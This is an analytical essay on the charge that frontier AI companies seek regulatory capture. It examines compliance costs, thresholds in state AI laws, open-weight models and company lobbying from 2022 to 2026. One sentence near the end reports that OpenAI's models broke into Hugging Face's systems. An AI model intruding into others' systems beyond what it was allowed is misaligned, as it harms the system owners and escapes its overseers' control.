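Andreessen and Sacks oppose most of the proposed rules for AI models. Ng and LeCun have narrower objections. Ng wants any necessary regulation to be thoughtful, and LeCun mainly objects to regulating research and development. Other critics want the government to regulate AI firmly and think the companies are trying to prevent that.

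Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, believes that Amodei means what he writes. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Anthropic was going ahead with plans to sell shares to the public. He adds that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing and auditing it wants the government to require of everyone.

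His most detailed objection is to the embedded evaluators. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators at Anthropic. He argues that if they earn as much as the company's engineers, the money will come from funders with a stake in the company, and if they are paid a fifth as much, they will soon apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company before its collapse. Amodei's November outline answers part of this objection because it would make evaluation a legal duty and let the government block training, though Congress would still have to decide who pays the evaluators.

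Timothy Noah made a similar distinction in The New Republic. He called Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI (Noah 2026, *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*).

The law professor Zephyr Teachout thinks the companies want to escape laws that already exist. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she lists their requests for immunity from laws against collusion, for a regulator that deals only with AI, and for preemption of state laws. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Both allege corrosive capture, whereas Sacks and Andreessen allege entry-barrier capture. Teachout's list describes the industry as a whole better than any one company. Anthropic, for example, rejects preemption by a weak federal law.

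Sacks agrees with these critics about antitrust, and told the companies in September to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He and Karpf both distrust METR, but they want opposite remedies. Government supervisors with the power to fine would address Karpf's objection but add to the costs that Sacks complains about. Both men could also be right about a badly designed law, if its audits were expensive and its evaluators never stopped anything.

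### The accusers' own interests

Many of the accusers would gain from lighter rules. LeCun worked for Meta, which relied on open models, and Andreessen sat on Meta's board. Andreessen Horowitz's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025) describes the firm as a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers. Ng runs AI Fund, which builds and invests in AI startups. Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in tech companies, as Gizmodo points out. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) describes tech leaders on both sides of the open-source dispute lobbying for rules that would favour them.

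None of this refutes them. If Casado says a reporting duty would burden startups, anyone can read the order and estimate the burden without knowing what his firm owns. His interest matters more when we have to take his word for something, as when he says most AI engineers are a "silent majority" whom the big companies don't represent. The same goes for Altman or Amodei when they say they are worried. A reader who dismisses LeCun because Meta paid him would also have to dismiss Amodei because he runs Anthropic, which would leave hardly anyone to listen to who knows the technology well.

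LeCun's case also shows how poorly an interest can explain an opinion. He has since left Meta, but he still argued for open-source AI in a 2026 keynote at the UN Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). People may keep the opinions they formed in an old job, but his salary at Meta can't fully explain his view.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered the charge in August 2026, in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that Silicon Valley has a shorthand that equates regulation with regulatory capture, and regulatory capture with concentration of power. He called this "an overly simplified picture of the world". Many people elsewhere think regulation restrains companies, and he didn't fully agree with them either, because the effect depends on what the rules contain. He compared good institutions to courts, which can seem stuffy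 and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

He then argued that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. He gave three examples:

- California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, which Anthropic supported, and SB 1047, an earlier bill about which it was ambivalent, exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost.
- The federal testing that Anthropic has advocated would be more rigorous for frontier models than for weaker ones.
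- *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from AI company employees, would in Anthropic's preferred version slow the very best models but not the ones catching up.

Amodei also denied that open-weight models are enough to spread power widely. He argued that anyone can download such a model, but running it at scale takes chips, so power would shift to whoever has the most chips. Those are roughly the frontier companies and perhaps their suppliers. He still wanted the rules to allow open weights and to include tests for those models as they approach the frontier.

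This responds to the claim that the rules would fall hardest on rivals, and it is the right kind of response because readers can check it against the text of a bill. But it overstates the exemption in SB 53. Amodei wrote that the law completely exempts companies below $500 million in revenue, but a smaller developer that trains a model above the law's compute threshold still has to publish information about it and report serious safety incidents.

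The argument about pacing is stronger but incomplete. A limit on only the best models would disadvantage the leader by letting rivals catch up. But the limit would then apply to those rivals too, making it hard for them to pull ahead. The rule would therefore hurt a leader that expected to keep its lead, but it might help one that expected to be overtaken.

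## Would the rules they ask for keep competitors out?

Whether the rules would keep competitors out depends on which companies have to follow them and how much this costs each one. A law can shut competitors out even if nobody wanted it to, so what chief executives believe is irrelevant to this part of the charge.

### How a company can profit from a rule that costs it money

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a company might welcome an expense. Suppose a rule costs a company $1 per sale but costs its rivals $3. The rivals have to raise their prices or sell less. The company can then take some of their customers, or raise its own price by, say, $2 and earn $1 more on each sale.

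A company can also attack its rivals through predatory pricing, selling at a loss until they give up. But that costs a lot of money, and the rivals may not believe it will last. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs* says that Salop and Scheffman considered raising rivals' costs a more credible threat. This strategy can pay off at once, even if every rival stays in business.

Hviid and Olczak add that the early theory dealt with variable costs, which grow with each sale. In 1968 Oliver Williamson, prompted by a case against an American mining company, described one example, a firm that negotiates higher wages for key workers. Higher wages raise every employer's costs, but they raise them most for the employer that needs the most labour per ton.

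The costs of complying with AI safety rules, such as paying for audits, are mostly fixed. Fixed costs don't change the expense of serving one more customer, so a rival that stays in business has little reason to raise its prices. Sacks is right that big companies can absorb these costs more easily, but they gain from this only if the costs force a rival to close, keep it out of the market, or make it spend less on research.

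### A worked example

In an illustration with invented figures, three companies have each trained a model large enough to fall under a safety law. Full compliance, including audits, testing and reports, costs $20 million a year.

| | Frontier company | Well-funded entrant | Small startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $200 million | $10 million |
| Yearly spending on AI research | $12 billion | $1.5 billion | $30 million |
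| Compliance as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 10% | 200% |
| Compliance as a share of research spending | 0.2% | 1.3% | 67% |
| Pays if the law has no exemption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pays if the law exempts revenue below $500 million | Yes | No | No |
| Pays if the law covers revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion | Yes | Yes | No |

Without an exemption, the startup closes or stops training large models. The frontier company can easily afford to comply, but it doesn't necessarily gain overall. If it keeps 40 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it has to gain $50 million in sales from departing rivals to recover its $20 million, and the startup's sales are only $10 million. If four frontier companies share the customers and each pays for its own compliance, rivals with $200 million in combined sales would have to leave the market for all four to break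 even.

A $20 million compliance cost would equal the entrant's entire revenue, but it wouldn't drive out a company that spends $1.5 billion a year on research. In this example, the law would ruin only companies so small that the frontier companies would gain little from their removal. The frontier companies might still want them gone, since one startup in a hundred may grow into a serious rival, but they would then be paying every year for protection against a competitor that might never have appeared.

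A revenue exemption spares both the startup and the entrant. The financial tests in Anthropic's June 2026 framework, used in the last row of the table, spare the startup but not the entrant. Amodei's claim that Anthropic designs its proposals to help smaller companies is therefore right about startups, but not about a new laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and sold very little. Such a laboratory is also the most likely to catch up with Anthropic. One reason to cover it is safety, since a model can be dangerous before it earns any money. The cost would be a modest 1.3 percent of its research budget.

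The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies to businesses of almost every size, so its effects on small firms are a better guide to an AI law with no exemption than to one that exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

### The thresholds in the state laws

California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "large frontier developer" as one whose annual gross revenue also exceeds $500 million (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025)). The heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for handling catastrophic risks, apply only to large frontier developers.

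Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a fairly basic transparency report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists its contents as the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on them. Most companies would tell their customers these things anyway, and a startup that could pay for a training run of 10²⁶ operations could surely afford to publish them.

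California's legislators changed these thresholds several times. California's earlier SB 1047 and the 2025 bill version of New York's RAISE Act both contained a dollar threshold. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an early version of SB 53 relied on computation alone and would have treated companies with large models the same regardless of their wealth. A later version set a revenue threshold of $100 million. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that the bill's author then raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, excluded models below the compute threshold, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

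The last three changes all made the bill less of a barrier to new companies. Removing the audits also lowered the largest companies' costs and left the public with less independent information about them. The changes should please someone worried about entry-barrier capture, but someone worried about corrosive capture would want to know who asked for them.

Thresholds can give companies a reason to stay below them. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* reports a concern that companies will train models with just under 10²⁶ operations, or restructure themselves to stay under $500 million in revenue. In the worked example, a company that grew past $500 million would immediately owe $20 million and would need about $550 million in revenue before the extra profit covered it. A fast-growing company would pass through that range in a few weeks or months. A slower one might prefer to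 stay small, which would benefit companies already above the threshold. Legislators could avoid this by phasing in the duties as revenue grows.

### Can the exemptions last?

In October 2026, David Sacks wrote that some ideas in a draft bill by Anthropic could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The draft set its compute threshold at 10²⁵ operations. On 30 November, he pointed out that this is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations behind the leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

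He has a good point about computation. A fixed compute threshold covers more companies every year even if nobody amends it. If the price of computation halved every two years, a training run that costs $80 million today would cost $10 million in six years. By then, a model far behind the best ones would count as "frontier" under the law. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also predicts that more models will cross SB 53's threshold over time.

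A financial test doesn't weaken as a run of 10²⁵ operations gets cheaper. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says the draft bill translates the June framework into legislative language. Under that framework's revenue and spending tests, Sacks's prediction would come true only if most of Silicon Valley grew into very large AI companies. He would be right if Congress kept the compute threshold and removed the financial tests.

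Legislators could also lower a threshold on purpose. California requires its Department of Technology to review SB 53's definitions every year and recommend updates, which might move the threshold in either direction. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definitions by regulation, but the Assembly's analysis lists that power among the provisions removed. As the bill moved through the legislature, its financial threshold only went up. But this is only one bill, and an accident involving a small company's model could quickly change the politics.

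Each additional law can also add fixed costs, since a company that operates across the United States might have to write separate reports for California, New York and a federal agency. Federal preemption of state laws, which OpenAI requested in 2025, would save a small company more money than Amodei's plan to let states pass stricter laws. It could lower the barrier to entry, but it could also give the industry the weak rules it wants and leave the public with less protection. Brookings expects differing state laws to be less of a burden in practice, because companies are unlikely to maintain different safety practices in different states.

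### Delay and discretion

A licence can cost far more than an audit, because a company has to wait for it. The well-funded entrant in the example spends $125 million a month on research. If it waited three months for permission to release its first frontier model, it would spend $375 million in the meantime, almost nineteen times its yearly compliance bill. Some of that money would pay for useful work on the next model, but the entrant would have only its older, weaker models to sell while the frontier company kept selling its last licensed model.

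A power to block models is a lower barrier than a licensing requirement, because most developers can go ahead and only those whose models look dangerous are delayed. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal was a bigger threat to new companies than SB 53 is. Anthropic's June framework is between the two, and would be closer to Altman's proposal if Congress followed Amodei's comparison with the FAA.

Officials would also have a lot of discretion. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that any process could avoid contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is still too immature. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports the blocking power anyway, since he thinks the alternative is to trust the companies to weigh the risks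 of their own products.

The large companies' lawyers and government contacts would help them most in disputed cases. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines out by judging whether the public needed them, not by charging high fees. An AI law would be less likely to keep competitors out if officials could consider only a model's danger, never whether the market had room for it, and if developers could go ahead after a set deadline. Amodei's proposal would meet the first condition by restricting the power to block models to four kinds of catastrophic risk.

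### Developers who give their models away

Open-weight developers are a special case because they lose control of a model when they publish its weights. Some duties are no harder for them than for other developers. They can write a safety framework, test a model, publish the results and build in safeguards before release. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that break into computer systems) and reduced it before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

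Duties that continue after release are harder for open-weight developers to meet. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, report incidents and suspend accounts. If a regulator orders it to withdraw the model, it can switch the model off the same day. An open-weight developer sees only what happens on its own servers, if it has any, and can't delete the copies that other people have downloaded. A law that let the government reverse a release would therefore work only on closed models. Regulators who understood this would want to be much surer about an open model before it came out, so its developer would probably face longer tests and stricter standards.

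Anthropic's June framework would require developers to protect their models from theft. Anyone can download published weights, so this duty must either end when a developer publishes them or forbid publication. The summary doesn't specify which, and a bill would have to. If legislators chose the second reading, or required every developer to be able to recall its model, they would implicitly ban open-weight models above the threshold.

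Stricter rules for open-weight models might be justified. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the fact that it can't be recalled once published is a good reason for caution, and the burden would reflect the danger rather than favouritism. But companies that keep their models closed would gain more from such rules than from a rule that put a few startups out of business. When a developer publishes a strong model, any company with enough chips can run it and sell access, and competition among these companies keeps prices low. Without such models, customers would have fewer cheap alternatives, and closed companies could raise their prices straight away, as in Salop and Scheffman's theory.

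How much the frontier companies would gain depends on how good the open models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts, for each major open-weight model, the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Private models may have reached these scores earlier, so the true gap could be larger.

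Other measurements also show a gap of months rather than years. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Open models may therefore look a little better on public tests than they are. Still, plenty of customers would accept a model a few months behind at a much lower price.

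### Who would lose from a waiting period?

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could later make much longer, would restrict research rather than sales. It would slow Anthropic's research more than that of a company whose models are less useful for research.

Lifland and his colleagues modelled the delay, assuming that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. Their median estimate is that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if the company kept it up throughout. Amodei says this version could grow over time (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)).

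Two months is a long time when rivals are so close. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after the first closed model with the same score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. (The 93-day gap includes the time since that release.) Ergo was 175 days behind at its release. The table shows how much sooner the leader could use a model of a given quality for research than its follower could, if the law made only the leader wait. It assumes that each company could start using a model for research on the day it came out.

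| Length of the wait | Leader's head start over a follower 64 days behind | Leader's head start over a follower 175 days behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 days | 175 days |
| 14 days | 50 days | 161 days |
| 60 days | 4 days | 115 days |
| 90 days | None: the follower starts 26 days earlier | 85 days |

If both companies have to wait, the head start goes back to 64 or 175 days. These figures are rough because companies finish their models before releasing them, and part of the wait might overlap with safety testing. But they show that a wait that applies only to the leader helps competitors catch up rather than keeping them out.

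The effect on competitors therefore depends largely on what "significantly greater capabilities" means. If a bill compares a new model with the best one anywhere, a follower that only catches up never has to wait. If it compares the model with the same company's previous one, leaders and followers near the frontier all have to wait, and they keep their relative positions. The second version would suit a company that is ahead, but it would also slow the whole field more, which is the purpose of the rule.

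An American open-weight developer such as Amazon would have an extra problem. It could promise not to use its new model to build a better one, but once the weights were public it couldn't stop anyone else from doing so. Congress might respond by making it withhold the weights until the wait was over. A 90-day delay would hurt an open-weight developer much more than a closed one, which would be selling its model the whole time. Ergo's six-month lag might spare it the delay, if legislators decided that a model that far behind was not near the frontier.

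The wait would hardly affect Moonshot. An American law could restrict what Moonshot sells in the United States, but it couldn't easily control which models the company's researchers use in China. Parekh reports that Amodei has noted that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Each time a leading company had to wait 90 days, it could lose between a quarter and a half of that lead.

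Amodei proposes slowing China down with export controls on chips. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now supports a bill called Chip Security as well as the two he backed in June. These controls fit the theory of raising rivals' costs better than anything else Anthropic has asked for. A developer needs chips to train every model and serve every customer, so a shortage raises both fixed and variable costs. American developers wouldn't bear this cost, and might even pay less for chips if Chinese buyers couldn't bid for them. Whatever their security benefits, the controls would burden the company behind the world's best open-weight model, so American startups might have fewer good models to download, even though they could buy as many chips as before.

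## Do the companies support binding bills when they arrive?

Most frontier companies have opposed the strictest bills and accepted milder ones. Anthropic came closest to an exception in 2024, when it gave qualified support to a strict California bill. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both backed a law that requires independent audits. The companies' letters to legislators also show which clauses they wanted to remove, which can be more informative than whether they called themselves supporters.

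### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

By the time Altman asked the Senate for licences, OpenAI had been lobbying in Brussels for almost a year. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes this lobbying, using documents that TIME obtained under freedom of information rules. The European Union's draft AI Act imposed its heaviest duties, such as traceability and human oversight, only on "high risk" AI, and some drafts suggested that all general-purpose systems were high risk. Three OpenAI employees raised this with European Commission officials in June 2022. In September OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system in itself, though customers might use it in high-risk ways.

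OpenAI also asked officials to

- scrap an amendment that would have made a system high risk if people could mistake its output for human work;
- exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions;
- let companies update a system quickly for safety reasons, without a lengthy official assessment first.

The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and the earlier suggestion that general-purpose systems were inherently high risk. It instead set a shorter list of requirements for "foundation models," an approach OpenAI told TIME it had supported. Legislators also added an exemption for minor uses, close to the one OpenAI wanted. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights said OpenAI "got what they asked for."

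OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for an overview of its approach, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Its request for quick safety updates is easy to defend, since making a company leave a known flaw in place while officials review the fix helps nobody. Its other requests would mainly have reduced its own duties. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to put the burden on companies that apply AI to risky tasks rather than on those that build general-purpose models, so we can't tell how much of the change OpenAI caused.

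This looks more like corrosive capture than entry-barrier capture. The lighter rules helped every developer of general-purpose models, including OpenAI's rivals, and left more of the compliance work to their customers, which are often smaller companies.

OpenAI wrote the white paper eight months before Altman's testimony, so it may have changed its mind. But that would not explain why Altman told reporters in London in May 2023 that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a warning he soon withdrew. Altman could consistently want licences for the most powerful models and object to rules about exam questions, but OpenAI did not propose such licences to the European officials in 2022. One of them told TIME that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

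### SB 1047, the strict California bill

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have required developers to have cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut down the whole system before they started training a very expensive model. It would also have required them to assess, before release, whether the model could cause critical harm, and would have prohibited them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

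The bill was in one way less demanding than Altman's 2023 proposal, because developers would have judged the risk themselves instead of waiting for a licence. OpenAI (2024) still opposed it, arguing in a letter of 21 August 2024 that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the risks concern national security, and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Google told lawmakers that the state would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Meta wrote that the bill would deter innovation and discourage releases of open models like its own Llama. Microsoft also sent lawmakers a long letter.

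OpenAI's opposition to the bill is good evidence against entry-barrier capture, mainly because the bill might have hurt Meta, a competitor. Meta argued that developers would stop publishing models if they could be held responsible for whatever other people did with them. OpenAI sold access to closed models and competed with Meta's Llama, so it stood to gain if Meta was right. The bill offered less of an advantage over startups because it exempted nearly all of them, so a company that wanted to shut them out would have had little reason to support it.

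Anthropic (2024), by contrast, wrote in July that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all the changes it listed. Under its version, developers would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not dictate what was in it. The state could step in before any harm occurred only if a developer failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the plan would help determine whether the developer had failed to take reasonable care and was therefore liable.

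Anthropic gave two reasons. AI safety science was so young that officials might require the wrong measures, and companies facing liability would have an incentive to find the right ones. It also argued that AI developers should be liable even though laptop makers are not, because a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help.

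On 15 August Wiener amended the bill. He said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments", though not everything Anthropic wanted (TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*). In a second letter six days later, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original bill and its own version.

| What Anthropic asked for | What the amended bill did |
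|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to an existing agency |
| Limit enforcement before harm occurs | Narrowed it substantially, though the Attorney General could still seek court orders |
| Drop the duty of cloud providers to check their customers | Kept it |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Kept the short deadline |
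| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Left them broad |

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* calls the limit on enforcement the most significant amendment and says that Anthropic requested it. California could no longer sue a company merely for negligent safety practices, and would have to wait until critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. The public lost little if Anthropic was right that officials didn't yet know which practices worked, but more if some companies were obviously careless and could have been stopped early.

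Anthropic also asked to remove a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, saying that it had nothing to do with catastrophic risk and might have unintended effects on the market. Both points are reasonable, but Anthropic sells AI models, and the section could have protected small customers from getting worse terms than large ones. On the other hand, Anthropic wanted a high cost threshold for companies that adapt someone else's model, so that only well-resourced ones would have to comply.

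In the August letter, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. He did not ask Newsom to sign it. This support was lukewarm, but Anthropic had promised to back the bill only if it got every amendment it wanted, and it got about half. Anthropic also said the burden of compliance was feasible for companies like itself, on the same day that OpenAI asked for the bill's defeat.

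Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as the companies had wanted, but partly for reasons that OpenAI had not given. He wrote that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and that it applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large system. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade groups had made the first argument in a May letter published by the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). Newsom rejected the claim that California had no role in regulating these risks, which was close to the centre of OpenAI's case.

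### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, was much milder. Large developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents, but the state doesn't decide what a good plan is.

In August 2025, while the legislature was considering the bill, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom asking that California treat a developer as compliant with state requirements once it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had already committed to federal testing, so under this proposal it would have met California's requirements before they became law.

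Lehane had a fair point about testing, because federal agencies have national security expertise that a state lacks. But a testing agreement would not replace SB 53's protections for whistleblowers or its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. The final bill adopted a narrow version of the idea, under which a California agency may accept federal rules or guidance in place of the state's if they are at least as strict. Lehane also asked the state to exempt small developers from duties that larger companies could bear more easily, which is the opposite of what we would expect from entry-barrier capture.

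Anthropic endorsed SB 53. It told the legislature that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", so it was agreeing to little extra work. It argued that competition might otherwise tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure, and that a law would hold them all to the same standard. Sincere concern would explain this argument, but so would a wish to burden competitors with work Anthropic was already doing.

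Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is hard to reconcile with Amodei's letter of the year before. He had warned that if companies only had to be transparent, they could declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. He also wanted stronger incentives, such as greater liability. SB 53 fines a company for breaking its own safety plan, but a company can avoid those fines by writing a weak plan and following it. Anthropic may have preferred a weak law to another veto.

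Legislators weakened the bill further in its last weeks. Besides dropping the audits, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made companies' risk assessments of internally used models confidential instead of public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the changes addressed opponents' concerns, but doesn't say which opponent asked for which change. Anthropic had wanted SB 1047 to leave out contractors and set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and SB 53 ended up doing both.

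The request that looks most like entry-barrier capture came from trade groups. The state Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet complained that SB 53 focused on large developers when small ones, such as DeepSeek, could also build dangerous models. Taken literally, the complaint was a request for rules that would cover more of the large companies' smaller competitors. But the groups also wanted lower penalties and 60 days to correct a violation, so they may have been looking for arguments against the bill rather than trying to extend it. Newsom's expert group had raised the same worry about small developers.

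New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed it in 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Legislators removed its audit requirement after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The center doesn't name the companies responsible. After negotiations with the governor, the law closely resembled California's. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for this version when she signed it in December 2025. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing it into federal law along with SB 53 and a pending Illinois bill, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* explains.

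### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act's binding rules for general-purpose models. Companies that refuse must show this by other means. The European Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

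The signatures are weak evidence of enthusiasm, since the law was already in force and signing made compliance simpler. Meta's refusal is more informative. It had objected to SB 1047 and now objected to an instrument that most of its competitors accepted. This is consistent with its greater exposure as a developer of open models, but also with a simpler wish to avoid regulation.

### Illinois and the return of audits

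Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, restored the audits that California and New York had dropped. Large developers must hire independent auditors every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law also has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and stronger whistleblower protections than California's. Fines can reach $3 million per violation.

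*Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout and that it passed the House 110–0. Much of the rest of the industry did not support it. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. NetChoice (2026) testified that the audits were impossible to carry out because nobody had yet established auditing standards or certified any auditors for frontier models.

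Concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, a state agency and the safety group Secure AI led to amendments. Schweikert reports that these changes clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include, and how to protect confidential information. Clearer qualifications for auditors probably improve the audits. Legislators also made the law easier on companies by ruling out lawsuits by private citizens and giving companies until 2028 to start the audits, a year after most of the law takes effect.

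The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that auditors will check only whether a company follows its own published plan, not whether the plan is good enough or the model is safe. Some companies make promises too vague to audit, such as saying they "may" seek outside advice. A company could therefore reduce its exposure by promising less.

OpenAI also supported SB 3444 in the same state that spring. Fortune (2026) reports that the bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage, including disasters involving biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". SB 3444 is the clearest case in these records of a frontier company seeking weaker rules for itself. It also makes OpenAI's support for SB 315 look less generous,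 because an annual audit costs far less than the damages from a single catastrophe.

OpenAI became more supportive of regulation after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. In August it asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On 9 September it endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent risk assessments and another on standards for AI auditors, as Forkast reported. The incident might have frightened OpenAI's executives, or convinced them that stricter rules were coming anyway.

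| Law | How demanding | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other companies and trade groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, drafts of 2022 | High: general-purpose systems might all count as high risk | Lobbied against this | — | Google and Microsoft lobbied for lighter duties |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | High: ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, shutdown ability, audits | Opposed | Qualified support after amendments | Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed |
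| SB 53, California, 2025 | Low: publish and follow a plan, report incidents | Asked to substitute other frameworks | Supported | Trade groups opposed it or wanted changes |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Moderate as first passed, low as signed | Supported the signed version | Supported the signed version | Industry pressure removed the audits |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Moderate: a voluntary route to meeting binding duties | Signed | Signed | Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed one chapter, Meta refused |
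| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Low to moderate: similar to SB 53, plus annual audits | Supported | Supported | Several trade groups opposed |

### Was the trouble with state rules, or with the drafting?

OpenAI defended its opposition to SB 1047 in 2024 by saying that it supported federal regulation. If that was its real objection, it should have been backing federal bills about as strict as SB 1047. Its letter named three bills it supported in Congress. By its own description, one backed the US AI Safety Institute, one widened access to research resources, and one paid for AI education. None of these would have required OpenAI to test a model or stopped it from releasing one. The federal commitments it cited were voluntary. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision and wanted to leave the matter to a Congress that had failed to act (The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic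 split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*).

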